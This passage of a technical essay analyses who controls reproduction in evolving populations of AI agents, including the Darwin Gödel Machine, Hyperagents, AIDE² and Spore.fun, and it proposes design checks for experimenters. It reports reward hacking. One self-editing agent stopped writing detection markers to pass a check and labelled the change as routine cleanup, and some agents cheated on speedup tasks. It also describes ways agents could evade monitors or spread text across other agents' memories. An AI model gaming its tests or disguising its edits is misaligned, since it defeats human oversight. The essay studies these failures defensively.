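Selfish agents did worst overall. Agents benefited from cooperating because a group hunted more successfully than one agent and shared the risk. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed one another as rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked them first. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents, which helped everyone, and used the surplus for their own families. The kin-focused agents survived more often than the universal agents that helped them. When Zhou and colleagues hid the agents' types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook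 cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost possible partners. Universal agents couldn't make this mistake because they helped agents of every type.

The paper's ethics section says that selfish agents may win when communication takes too many resources, which contradicts the paper's own results. In the setting with less time to talk, selfish agents survived in only one of four runs.

The selfish agents failed partly because the simulation was designed so that newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from a parent, which selfish parents did not give. There were also only four or eight runs per setting, and survival to step 80 doesn't show which type was most numerous. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that competition for resources must favour selfishness. They suggest that selfish types lose where getting food and raising offspring both depend on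 help from others.

A shared pool of computing time may not have this property, because an agent can flood a scheduler without anyone's help. Type E would stop spreading only if its behaviour hurt it elsewhere. For example, if the other coding agents refused to work with E and this cut its output by more than about 7%, its number of offspring would fall from 1.08 to below 1. The others would have to recognise E reliably, which the reciprocal agents had trouble doing. An experimenter can stop E more simply by metering the scheduler.

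Cooperation may also reflect training more than selection, as TerraLingua suggests of its agents. Tierra's social programs, which had no such training, evolved only after the hyper-parasites had left them surrounded by close relatives, and the cheaters still invaded them. If an experimenter relies on agents' good habits to keep a shared pool fair, selection will probably weaken those habits when they are heritable and agents that take more reproduce more.

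### Places that never fall vacant

A place in the population is a resource too, and an agent that never has to leave keeps it indefinitely. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, tested what happens when occupants stay. They used a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each with its own tiny neural network. An empty cell could come alive only by taking a mutated copy of a living neighbour's network, and living cells sometimes replaced their own networks in the same way. Some runs had a "budget", which limited how many generations a cell could live. The budget did not ration energy or computing time, so the experiment compares populations with and without turnover but does not directly test quotas.

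Two of the settings differed only in this limit. When cells had to die after four generations, new cells kept filling the gaps, and many different networks persisted through 1,000 generations. Without a limit, the grid filled up. Few cells died after that, so few new ones formed, and the number of distinct networks rose and then fell.

A lifespan can also be too short for a population to survive. In 4 of the 24 settings, populations died out within a few tens of generations. All 4 combined the four-generation limit with a 50% chance per generation that a cell would take a neighbour's mutated network. Populations with the same chance survived when cells could live for eight generations. Jain and colleagues explain that cells with the shorter limit often replaced a working network before they had time to spread it.

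For coding agents, this suggests giving each agent a place in the population and computing time for only a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, the first 100 agents could fill the population and shut out better newcomers. The period needs to be long enough for the outer loop to test an agent and copy it if it does well. As with any removal by age, the experimenter still needs a ranking to choose the replacements.

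### Agents that earn their own computing time

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) suggest that markets, users and other agents could select among groups of language-model agents, replacing a predefined measure of fitness. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an early step in this direction, a self-replicating program on the Ethereum blockchain, which is a public ledger kept by many computers. The aim was an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans", and the program ran on a test network in 2022.

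Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network tried this with real money in Spore.fun, which they launched in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months through the agents' posts, blockchain records and interviews with its developers. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for computing from the proceeds. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent's program created offspring. An agent that missed this target within a set period, for example 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

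Offspring inherited a file of settings, such as how often to post and how to word prompts, with random changes. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held the parent's token also voted on its children's characteristics. Hu and Rong say that a dead agent's money went to a communal treasury, while *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* says that it returned to the parent. The difference matters for selection because the second rule lets a lineage keep its wealth when its members fail.

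The original agent had 2 children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had 6, 4 and 1 members. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, while the original agent survived with a token worth $1.1 million.

The developers set the threshold, but traders determined which tokens reached it, so no single person decided which agents reproduced. People often buy such tokens to resell them, and a trader who expects others to buy has a reason to buy regardless of what the agent is like. The tokens of Adam and Eve attracted large sums almost as soon as they existed, before traders could have learned much about either agent. Spore.fun was therefore closer to natural selection in a human environment than to breeding, although Boudry might count the traders as breeders with varied tastes.

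It is doubtful that selection changed the agents at all. Thirteen births are too few to separate a useful trait from luck, and Hu and Rong don't show that any inherited setting raised a token's value. Adam and Eve had identical code, yet Adam posted that he wanted no human involvement in his descendants, while Eve welcomed it. The difference came from what each had stored in memory while talking to people online. Users also found that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by saying it often enough.

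The clearest adaptation came from the developers. Traders and automated programs known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and immediately bought up each new token, which ruined it for other buyers. After snipers ruined the first launches, the developers had the parent spread its money over seven candidate tokens and keep the one least affected. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers switched to launching in several random phases, and the parent dropped any candidate with suspicious early purchases. People wrote these defences, without any mutation or inheritance, though Hu and Rong describe the process as an arms race.

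Spore.fun gave up much of the control that an experimenter would normally keep, though its developers could still switch off any agent and X could limit or suspend an agent's account. Its agents ran in sealed areas of processors, where even the hardware's owner can't see or alter a running program. Ray, by contrast, had confined Tierra to a virtual computer because he feared that programs evolving on real machines could become hard to eradicate.

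If the coding agents sold their repairs to outside customers, the same calculation would apply as for the shared pool. An agent that did 10% fewer repairs to make time for self-promotion, but earned 20% more per repair, would earn 8% more than a rival and could buy 8% more computing time. The experimenter can shrink a shared pool but doesn't set a limit on income from customers. It would be safer to pay all the income into an account that the agents can't use, and to give each agent a fixed quota from it. The outer loop should then copy agents according to tests of their repairs, because copying them according to income would still let the self-promoters spread.

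## Deciding which parts of their own code agents may change

Coding agents can edit programs, including the copying gate, the ranking, the test and the quotas, so the experimenter has to decide which code they may change. If agents can rewrite these programs, the experimenter's choices about copying, removal and resources last only until an agent changes them. But if agents can't edit anything, the only variation is what the experimenter supplies.

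### Six layers of code

| Layer | Example of an edit | Control the experimenter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | A note that says to try the smallest repair first | Which instructions and lessons pass from parent to copy |
| Tools | A tool that searches a whole program at once | What agents can do and which files they can reach |
| Agent scaffold | Making three attempts and submitting the best | How agents work, how long they take and what they log |
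| Procedure that writes new variants | Proposing several small changes instead of one large one | Which new types arise, and how often |
| Test | Skipping tasks that crash | Which agents score well |
| Outer loop | Giving more places to newer agents | Which agents leave copies and which disappear |

Edits to the first four layers affect variation, meaning which new types of agent appear, but the experimenter's test and outer loop still determine which types spread. Letting agents edit the test or the outer loop gives them control over selection.

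This division works only if the layers are separate. When agents start their own copies, a scaffold edit that makes an agent copy itself sooner affects selection directly. And if the test relies on a log that the scaffold writes, an agent that can edit its scaffold can edit part of the test.

The procedure that writes variants needs special care because a change to it can protect itself from later edits. If the procedure instructs every parent not to edit a certain file, all descendants will inherit that file unchanged, whether or not it is useful.

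Some agents also edit themselves between tests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task. Changes that vanish when the task ends are not heritable. If an agent saves them, its copies may inherit untested code, so the outer loop should copy the version it tested rather than the running one.

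### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. With such a proof, it could even rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs (*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026). Nobody can prove in practice that a new tool will help a language-model agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with tests (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). Tests detect only the harm they measure, so letting an agent change every layer of its code is riskier with tests than with proofs.

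The system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each new agent then comes about in five steps:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
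4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt 200.
5. The outer loop adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Otherwise it discards the agent.

The removal step therefore ignores scores except as a check for broken agents, and the ranking acts only through the choice of parents. An agent with score a (as a fraction) and n working children has a weight of

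1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible.

| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05 |

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has nine working children is about as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. This keeps one successful agent from taking over the archive, and no agent can raise its chances by copying itself quickly.

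The agents could edit their prompts, tools and scaffold. The language models, the step in which o1 proposes improvements, the tests and the outer loop stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the outer loop fixed because evolving it too could have required far more computing.

### What self-editing and the archive added

After the run had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The agents had learned to view files by line and replace short passages, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

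Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

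Removing the archive did the most damage. Without it, all later agents had to build on a bad edit, whereas the full system could return to older agents. The winning lineage on SWE-bench twice included an agent that scored worse than its parent, and a rule that always picked the best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

Self-editing also mattered, since progress soon slowed when the first agent wrote all the changes. This suggests that later agents had become better at writing successors as well as at repairing software. But a two-week run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-editing or without the archive, so some of the full system's advantage may come from the extra spending.

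The Polyglot result shows how selection can inflate a score. The winning agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to choose among agents, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about 14% on both. The top scorer among dozens of agents has usually had some luck as well as skill, so an experimenter should retest it on tasks that were not used to choose it.

The o1 model also saw SWE-bench's private tests when it proposed improvements, so it could have leaked answers that parents then wrote into their successors. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, which memorised SWE-bench answers can't explain. Hiding the private tests from o1 would still have been safer.

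### The agent that removed the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. After long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's results, such as a list of passed tests, without running the tool. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to its records whenever a tool ran. A checking program then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. Agents could score up to 2 points.

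One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored the full 2 points without solving it, after only two rounds of edits in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the model had nothing to imitate and the checking program found nothing.

The agents could not change the checking program, which the researchers had hidden from them during editing. But the program depended on markers that the scaffold wrote, and agents could edit the scaffold. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so a reviewer who read only the comments would have taken it for routine cleanup. The agent may not have been trying to defeat the check, but selection would favour the edit either way, as it favoured the Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested.

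Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking program, so hiding it did help. A stronger remedy is to have a separate service run the tools and keep its own log, which no scaffold edit can alter.

The sandbox could not have prevented this, because the markers were inside it with the agent. Zhang and colleagues protected the host computer by running all the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and monitoring the changes. In the notes to their published code, they call overtly malicious actions highly unlikely, but warn that agents' code may still behave destructively.

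### Agents that edit the procedure for writing variants

In the original system, agents implemented improvements that a fixed step had proposed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, let agents change that step too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part solves tasks and the other rewrites the whole program, including itself. The researchers kept the test, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and how parents were chosen fixed, to prevent cheating and keep runs comparable.

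On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original system. They had a clearer advantage on tasks other than coding, where skill at the task doesn't help an agent rewrite its own code. When predicting which research papers a conference would accept, hyperagents had a median accuracy of 71% over five runs, compared with zero for the original system. Both started from zero because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The original system reached 59% when the researchers adapted its proposal step to the task by hand, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

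Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting part had improved in general. They moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the rewriting part fixed while it produced 50 new agents.

| Parts taken from the evolved hyperagent | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 new agents |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task-solving part only | 10 points |
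| Rewriting part only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the rewriting part. It had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier agents had tried, though the designers had asked for neither. The supply of variation can therefore evolve. Changes in round 50 may differ in kind from those in round 1, so safeguards that worked early on may no longer be suitable.

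*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a similar design, MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a slow loop edits the skill that guides a faster improvement loop. It cautions that benchmark gains in such systems do not by themselves show that the systems are safe or that they have improved beyond what the benchmark covers.

### A research agent with a hidden grade

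Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built AIDE², which improves an agent that does AI research tasks. Another agent proposes rewrites of the research agent's code. The research agent then works on the tasks with a fixed dollar budget and sees only a public score. The outer loop grades the results on separate data that the research agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far.

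In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, so luck in the grading can't explain all of the improvement. Two other full runs kept two and four rewrites.

The rewrites could change how the research agent searched for solutions, what it remembered and which solution it submitted. The rule for keeping rewrites, the hidden grade, the budgets and the language models stayed fixed. The agent that proposed the rewrites also stayed fixed, except in one experiment where an evolved agent took over that role. The evolved agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed agent, but three runs each are too few to show which was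 better.

Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speedup held when that code ran inside the training of a real model. Cheating fell from 55% of 38 cases (about 21) for the first agent to 32% (about 12) for the final one, even though the grade didn't measure cheating. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the numbers are small and come from a single lineage. A hidden grade may have helped, because tricks that raise only the public score don't improve an agent's chance of selection.

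The final agent's code contained a patch that changed how one task was scored. Without the patch, the scoring script crashed on all the task's cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired this fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch also means that the agent's code could alter the scoring, and a different patch might hide the failure altogether. An experimenter who finds even a helpful edit of this kind should fix the fault in the test itself and then prevent agents' code from altering the scoring.

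### Letting agents choose the parents

Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which belongs to the outer loop. Each run always used the newest agent's version of the rule. All five runs started with random choice and soon arrived at rules that combined an agent's score with a bonus for having few children. These runs reached an average score of 0.491 across two test tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reason to expect better results from letting agents rewrite this rule.

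The set-up also lets natural selection act on the rules for picking parents. The newest agent picks a parent, whose child becomes the next newest agent and usually inherits the parent's rule. A rule that picks the highest scorer will often be replaced, because that agent may carry a different rule. Rules that favour their own carriers should therefore tend to stay in force, even if scores fall.

Zhang and colleagues don't report any rule for choosing parents that outright favoured the agent carrying it. Some later rules gave a bonus to recently added agents, which can be a sensible way to explore but also favours the agent carrying the rule. Five runs are too few to show that self-favouring rules won't arise. An experimenter who wants agents' ideas about parent choice could let them propose rules, then test each one in a separate run before adopting it.

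The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, uses a different parent rule, which its designers chose and the agents can't edit. The rule favours agents whose descendants have done well, not just agents with high scores of their own.

### When the test evolves too

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluators, the programs that score agents, evolve alongside the agents. The objective can change only between stages of the search, called epochs, so agents in the same epoch face the same standard, but scores from different epochs may not be comparable. On two coding benchmarks, the resulting agents beat a comparison system called HGM-H. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary.

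Researchers can check an evolved evaluator on coding tasks because these have known right answers. The system is also meant for writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. On those tasks, agents and evaluators could drift together towards work that scores well but has little value. A sample of human-scored work that neither the agents nor the evaluators can change would help reveal this drift.

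| System | What could evolve | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts, tools, scaffold | Models, proposal step, test, outer loop |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that writes variants | Model, test, outer loop |
| Hyperagents with editable parent choice | The same, plus the choice of parents | Model, test, rest of the outer loop |
| AIDE² | Research agent's scaffold, including its search method and memory | Models, budgets, hidden grade, rule for keeping rewrites |
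| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and evaluators | The objective within each epoch |

### Programs that build their own offspring

The idea of letting programs control variation while selection depends on an outside score is older than language-model agents. In autoconstructive evolution, which Lee Spector introduced in 2001, the programs in the population, rather than the outer loop, have to produce the next programs. *Evolving the Structure of Evolution Strategies* (2016) explains that Spector's programming language, Push, was designed to make this possible. Lo and Zhao describe the mechanisms of reproduction and variation as evolving within the individuals.

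A program in such a system must both solve the experimenter's problem and build working children. If none of its children run, it leaves no descendants, even if it solves the problem perfectly. Spector and Robinson tried such a system in 2002, using it to find a formula that fits a set of data. According to *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms using Linear Genetic Programming* (2021), they found that under most conditions the population quickly became able to reproduce and soon afterwards began to score better.

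The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly discards agents that can no longer edit code. Autoconstructive evolution is still artificial selection, like livestock breeding, as long as the score determines which programs reproduce. Harris's model of self-designing AI covers the same arrangement.

### Replicators that nobody programmed

*Computational Life* (2024) describes an experiment that began with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The researchers repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated the halves again. The joined program could overwrite any part of itself as it ran, so either half could change the other. The experiment had no score, no outer loop that picked parents and no command for copying a program.

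At first, the programs altered one another more or less at random. In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators, which are programs that copy themselves over their partners, arose within 16,000 rounds of pairing. Both copies could then overwrite other programs. Replicators arose even when the researchers added no random mutations, because the programs created enough variation by altering one another.

The programming language made this easier. It had an instruction for copying a single byte, so a replicator needed only a short loop that applied it along its own length. The researchers also tried a language with just one kind of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. Self-copying programs are possible in that language, but none arose. The risk therefore depends on how much correct code a program needs to copy itself.

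In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) give a similar population a task to study how self-copying and problem-solving evolve together. The population starts as random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s processor, and replication again has to arise from mutations and encounters between programs.

A copying gate would miss replicators of this kind because the number of programs never changes. The equivalent among coding agents would be text that gets agents to copy it into other agents' memories. Suppose one of the 100 coding agents has such a note, and each round every agent with the note copies it into the memory of one randomly chosen agent. After seven rounds, about 63 agents would have it, but the gate would have recorded no extra copies of any agent. Language models can follow written instructions, so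 a single sentence might be enough, whereas the random programs had to assemble a working loop.

The simplest protection is to let each agent write only to its own heritable code. If agents need to exchange messages, the outer loop can delete the messages before copying an agent. An agent could still move a message into its own memory, so the experimenter should also search for passages that appear in many unrelated lineages.

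### How often a fast-copying variant appears

Random mutations seldom produce a useful new trait, but a language model that edits code on purpose may do so often. Suppose the 100 coding agents all start as type A and copy themselves at their own rates. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of becoming type B, which copies 1.2 times as fast, 100 copies a round will produce one B agent every ten rounds on average. If deliberate edits raise the chance to 5%, the same 100 copies will produce an average of five B agents in the first round. An edit that skips a slow check could make an agent copy faster, even if the agent made it only to save time.

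The table shows the result under random removal and under the earlier ranking that made B shrink, where survival is proportional to the squared score. Both results assume that no edit turns B back into A.

| Chance that a copy of A becomes B | New B agents in the first round | Rounds until B is half the population, random removal | Long-run share of B, ranked by squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | about 29 | 0.4% |
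| 1% | 1 | about 16 | 4% |
| 5% | 5 | about 8 | 23% |
| 20% | 20 | about 3 | 100% |

Under random removal, B takes over in every case, and a larger supply of new B agents only speeds this up. The ranking can limit B's share of the population, but it can't eliminate B while new B agents keep arriving. At a supply of 5%, B makes up almost a quarter of the population in the long run, even though the ranking removes B agents faster than they copy themselves.

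Without new B agents, the ratio of B to A would fall by a sixth each round. But if more than a sixth of A's copies turn into B, A loses agents faster than the ranking can restore its share, and A dies out. Raising the scores to the fourth power would lift this limit to about 42%. If 5% of A's copies turned into B, the same change would reduce B's long-run share from 23% to 6%.

The 5% figure is invented, but large changes are common when language models edit agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code. These failures are easy to catch because a broken agent fails its first test. An agent that works almost as well as its parent but copies itself faster is harder to notice, so the outer loop should time each new agent's copying in addition to scoring its repairs.

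Faster copying gives B no advantage if the outer loop makes every copy, but the same arithmetic applies to edits that game the test. The agent that removed the markers needed only two rounds of editing in its lineage. So an experimenter who moves from random mutation to deliberate edits should expect agents to find loopholes in the first few rounds, even ones that once took hundreds of rounds to find.

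## Checking who controls reproduction in a running experiment

Agents that edit their own code can find a loophole within a few rounds, so a review of the design before the run starts isn't enough. A reviewer can check a running experiment in four steps:

1. Answer the four design questions from the program itself.
2. Compare agents' scores with the number of offspring they leave.
3. Use the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to separate the causes of a change in the average score.
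4. Compare the run with a version that has no selection.

### Reading the answers from the code

Descriptions of a system often simplify the details that determine who controls reproduction. Zhang and colleagues write in their main text that each parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine studies its own test logs and proposes its next change, but in the system they ran, a separate model made the proposals. Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun's founding rules allow only AI to create AI and limit people to watching, trading and voting. The developers nevertheless rewrote the launch procedure twice.

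| Question | What to find in the program | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a copy? | Every command that can start a new agent | An agent's own process can run one of them |
| Does removal rank candidates? | The values that the removal step reads | The program logs scores, but the removal step never reads them |
| Do agents compete for resources? | The meter for time and money, and the account it charges | A helper's hours don't count against the agent that started it |
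| Can agents change heritable code? | Every file and service that an agent can write to | The list includes the scoring code or anything the scoring code reads |

Small details in a simulator can change who controls reproduction. *TerraLingua*'s simulator collects all the agents' chosen actions, then carries them out in random order. If it carried out each action as soon as the agent replied, agents that answered quickly would reach the food first.

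Lists of permissions can also be wrong, so the reviewer should run a dummy agent that tries to start a copy, overwrite the scoring code and have its hours counted against another agent. Hintze (2026) had to close a similar loophole in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, where small language models reproduced by writing out a program that trained their offspring. Each model ran in a sandbox where it couldn't use the network, start other processes or read another model's directory. Without the last restriction, an offspring could have copied its parent's weights file instead of reproducing through the program.

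### Comparing offspring with scores

A lineage record should identify an agent's parent, what triggered the copy, the version of its heritable code, its scores, and when it started and stopped. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models (which score outputs during training) and deployment settings. The reviewer should also count the running agents and compare the total with the register, because an unregistered agent has no record to inspect.

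With these records, the reviewer can split one round's agents into high and low scorers and count each group's living descendants a few rounds later. Suppose 50 high-scoring A agents and 50 low-scoring B agents copy at their own rates, and the outer loop removes the surplus at random. After five rounds, the average A founder has 0.57 living descendants and the average B founder has 1.43. If the outer loop assigns copies by score instead, the two figures swap.

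Only offspring that can reproduce should count toward a model's fitness. Hintze sampled 20 offspring from one model in each of three generations. Of the 60, 43 were exact copies, and the other 17 had errors that stopped them from reproducing. Counting every birth would have overstated the models' fitness by about 40%. Counting grandchildren avoids most of this error.

The shape of the family tree may also help show who controls reproduction. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala and colleagues compared a system in which self-copying had to evolve with one in which they had hard-wired it. They labelled each program with the task its lineage had most recently solved. With hard-wired copying, lineages reached a given task from a narrower range of earlier tasks at every mutation rate they tried. But the programs were tiny, and both family trees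 had a clear structure, so a wide range of earlier tasks is at most a reason to check who is making the copies.

Long-running agents produce more logs than people can read. TerraLingua used a language model to label each agent's actions and then check the labels against the raw log. The model ran outside the simulated world, so the agents couldn't see its labels or adapt to them.

### Splitting a change in score into its causes

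An average score can rise even when the ranking has no control over reproduction. The Price equation, published by George Price in 1972, separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes between parent and offspring. Let z be an agent's score, f its realised fitness and z′ the average score of its offspring. A bar marks an average over the population. From one round to the next, the average score changes by

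Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (f/f̄)(z′ − z).

Harris derives this by weighting each parent by its number of offspring. A parent with twice the average number counts twice, so the new average score is the average of (f/f̄) × z′. Harris then writes z′ as z plus the change from parent to offspring and subtracts the old average, which gives the two terms.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if agents with higher scores leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if score and offspring are unrelated. The other term is the average difference in score between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. Harris calls it the mutation term, and for coding agents it includes every deliberate edit by a language model.

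In an even mix of A and B, the average score is 55%. When the agents copy at their own rates, they make 1.1 copies on average, so A makes 0.91 times the average and B makes 1.09 times. A scores 5 points above the average and B scores 5 points below it. The covariance is therefore ½ × (−0.09 × 5) + ½ × (0.09 × −5), or about −0.45 points. The reviewer can then apply the equation again to the removal step:

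| Removal rule | Selection during copying | Selection during removal | Average score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.45 | 0 | 54.5% |
| Survival in proportion to score | −0.45 | +0.45 | 55.0% |
| Survival in proportion to squared score | −0.45 | +0.91 | 55.5% |

When agents survive in proportion to their scores, their own copying cancels the effect of the ranking, so the average score doesn't change. A reviewer who saw only the flat average might conclude that the ranking was broken or that the agents had nothing left to improve.

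Edits can hide the problem in the opposite way. Suppose removal is random, but a language model's edits make each copy 1 point better than its parent. The selection term is −0.45 and the mutation term is +1, so the average rises by about 0.55 points. The experiment appears to be going well, but selection still favours B, and the average would start to fall if the edits stopped helping.

A single round is weak evidence, because chance typically moves the selection term by about 0.3 points when each of the 100 agents attempts 100 test tasks. But over ten rounds of random removal, the selection terms add up to about −3.6 points, and chance moves that total by only about 0.9 points either way.

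The equation works for any trait the experimenter can measure, and it should be applied to more than the test score. In an even mix of A and D, the type that behaves well only under test, selection has no effect on the test score but lowers the score on ordinary work by 0.45 points in the first round. The equation should also be applied to copying speed. If the selection term for speed stays positive round after round, fast copiers are gaining, even if scores are rising too.

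### Comparing the run with one that has no selection

The Price equation can show that agents with a trait reproduced more, but not why. They may have done so by chance, or because their lineage had some other advantage. If the most successful lineage happens to begin every prompt with "Hello", the greeting will spread even though it doesn't help the agents reproduce.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's neutral comparison shows how much chance alone could do by using a shadow model, which is identical to the original system but has no selection. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish built one for Ecolab, a simulation of competing species. Whenever the real species' populations changed, the program shuffled the changes and applied them to shadow species, so that no shadow species had a lasting advantage. Standish then added up how far each real species exceeded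 its shadow. Totals up to 50 individuals were about as common in both versions, but a species that passed 50 had very probably spread because of its traits. *Diversity Evolution* reports that Rechtsteiner and Bedau later devised a general shadow model, so researchers don't have to build a new one for each system.

For coding agents, the simplest version draws every parent at random, but this adds more randomness than the real run has. A type that starts at 50% could end at about 20% to 80% after ten rounds. Shuffling the real offspring counts among the agents narrows the range to about 35% to 65%, and the reviewer can do this from the logs without running any agents.

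This comparison shows whether selection is at work, but not whether the experimenter's test is directing it. To find out, the experimenter can run the agents again and shuffle their scores before the outer loop uses them. If a trait still spreads, it can do so without being favored by the test. The table gives the expected share of B after ten rounds, starting from 50%.

| Real run | Share of B | With shuffled scores | With shuffled offspring counts |
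|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop allots copies by score | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| Agents copy themselves, random removal | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| Agents copy themselves, survival by score | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| Agents copy themselves, survival by squared score | 14% | 86% | 50% |

When survival is proportional to score, the real run looks the same as one without selection. Shuffling the scores shows that B would take over if the ranking failed. Neither comparison can distinguish a useful trait from a greeting that spreads with it. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to add the greeting to some randomly chosen agents and see whether they leave more offspring than the others.

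*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), a study of simulated creatures, summarises a whole run in one number by squaring every increase in a type's share of the population and adding up the results. Squaring makes small random changes count for little. But the total is the same whether A takes over because of the outer loop or B takes over in spite of it, so it can't show who controls reproduction.

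The measure also depends on how often researchers sample the population. For B's rise from 50% to 86%, it is 0.014 if they sample every round, but 0.13 if they sample only at the start and end. Population size can also distort comparisons. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), some differences in activity between versions of the simulation reversed when the researchers corrected for the total amount of living matter. Runs are therefore comparable only if researchers sample them at the same interval and measure shares instead of raw counts.

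### How seven systems answer the four questions

| System | What starts a copy | What removal depends on | Who or what allots resources | What can evolve | Kind of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard genetic algorithm | Outer loop | Score | Outer loop | Candidate solutions | Artificial |
| AlphaEvolve | Outer loop | Score | Outer loop | Programs that a language model edits | Artificial |
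| Darwin Gödel Machine | Outer loop, which picks parents mainly by score | Whether the agent still works | Outer loop | Prompts, tools, scaffold | Artificial |
| Avida | The programs | Chance or age | Simulator, which gives more time for chosen tasks | Whole program, including how it copies itself | Mixed |
| TerraLingua | The agents | Starvation or age | Competition for food | Personality traits | Natural |
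| Spore.fun | A fixed rule, when a token reaches $500,000 | Missing that target | Traders | Settings | Mostly natural |
| Tierra | The programs | Age and errors | Competition for memory and processor time | Whole program, including how it copies itself | Natural |

Hintze defines a genetic algorithm by the external program that copies and alters the candidates. In AlphaEvolve, a language model makes the alterations but doesn't reproduce. A more capable model could therefore speed up such a system without changing who controls it.

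Avida is hard to classify because the experimenter chooses which tasks earn processor time, but any other trait that speeds up copying also spreads. Spore.fun counts as mostly natural selection because, as Najarro and colleagues point out, its selection pressure comes from the outside environment rather than from preset benchmarks.

### Which changes put reproduction out of the experimenter's control

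Giving agents the copy trigger and dropping the ranking are much more dangerous together than separately. The table shows B's share after ten rounds, again starting from 50%.

| | Survival by squared score | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop copies every agent once | 2.5% | 50% |
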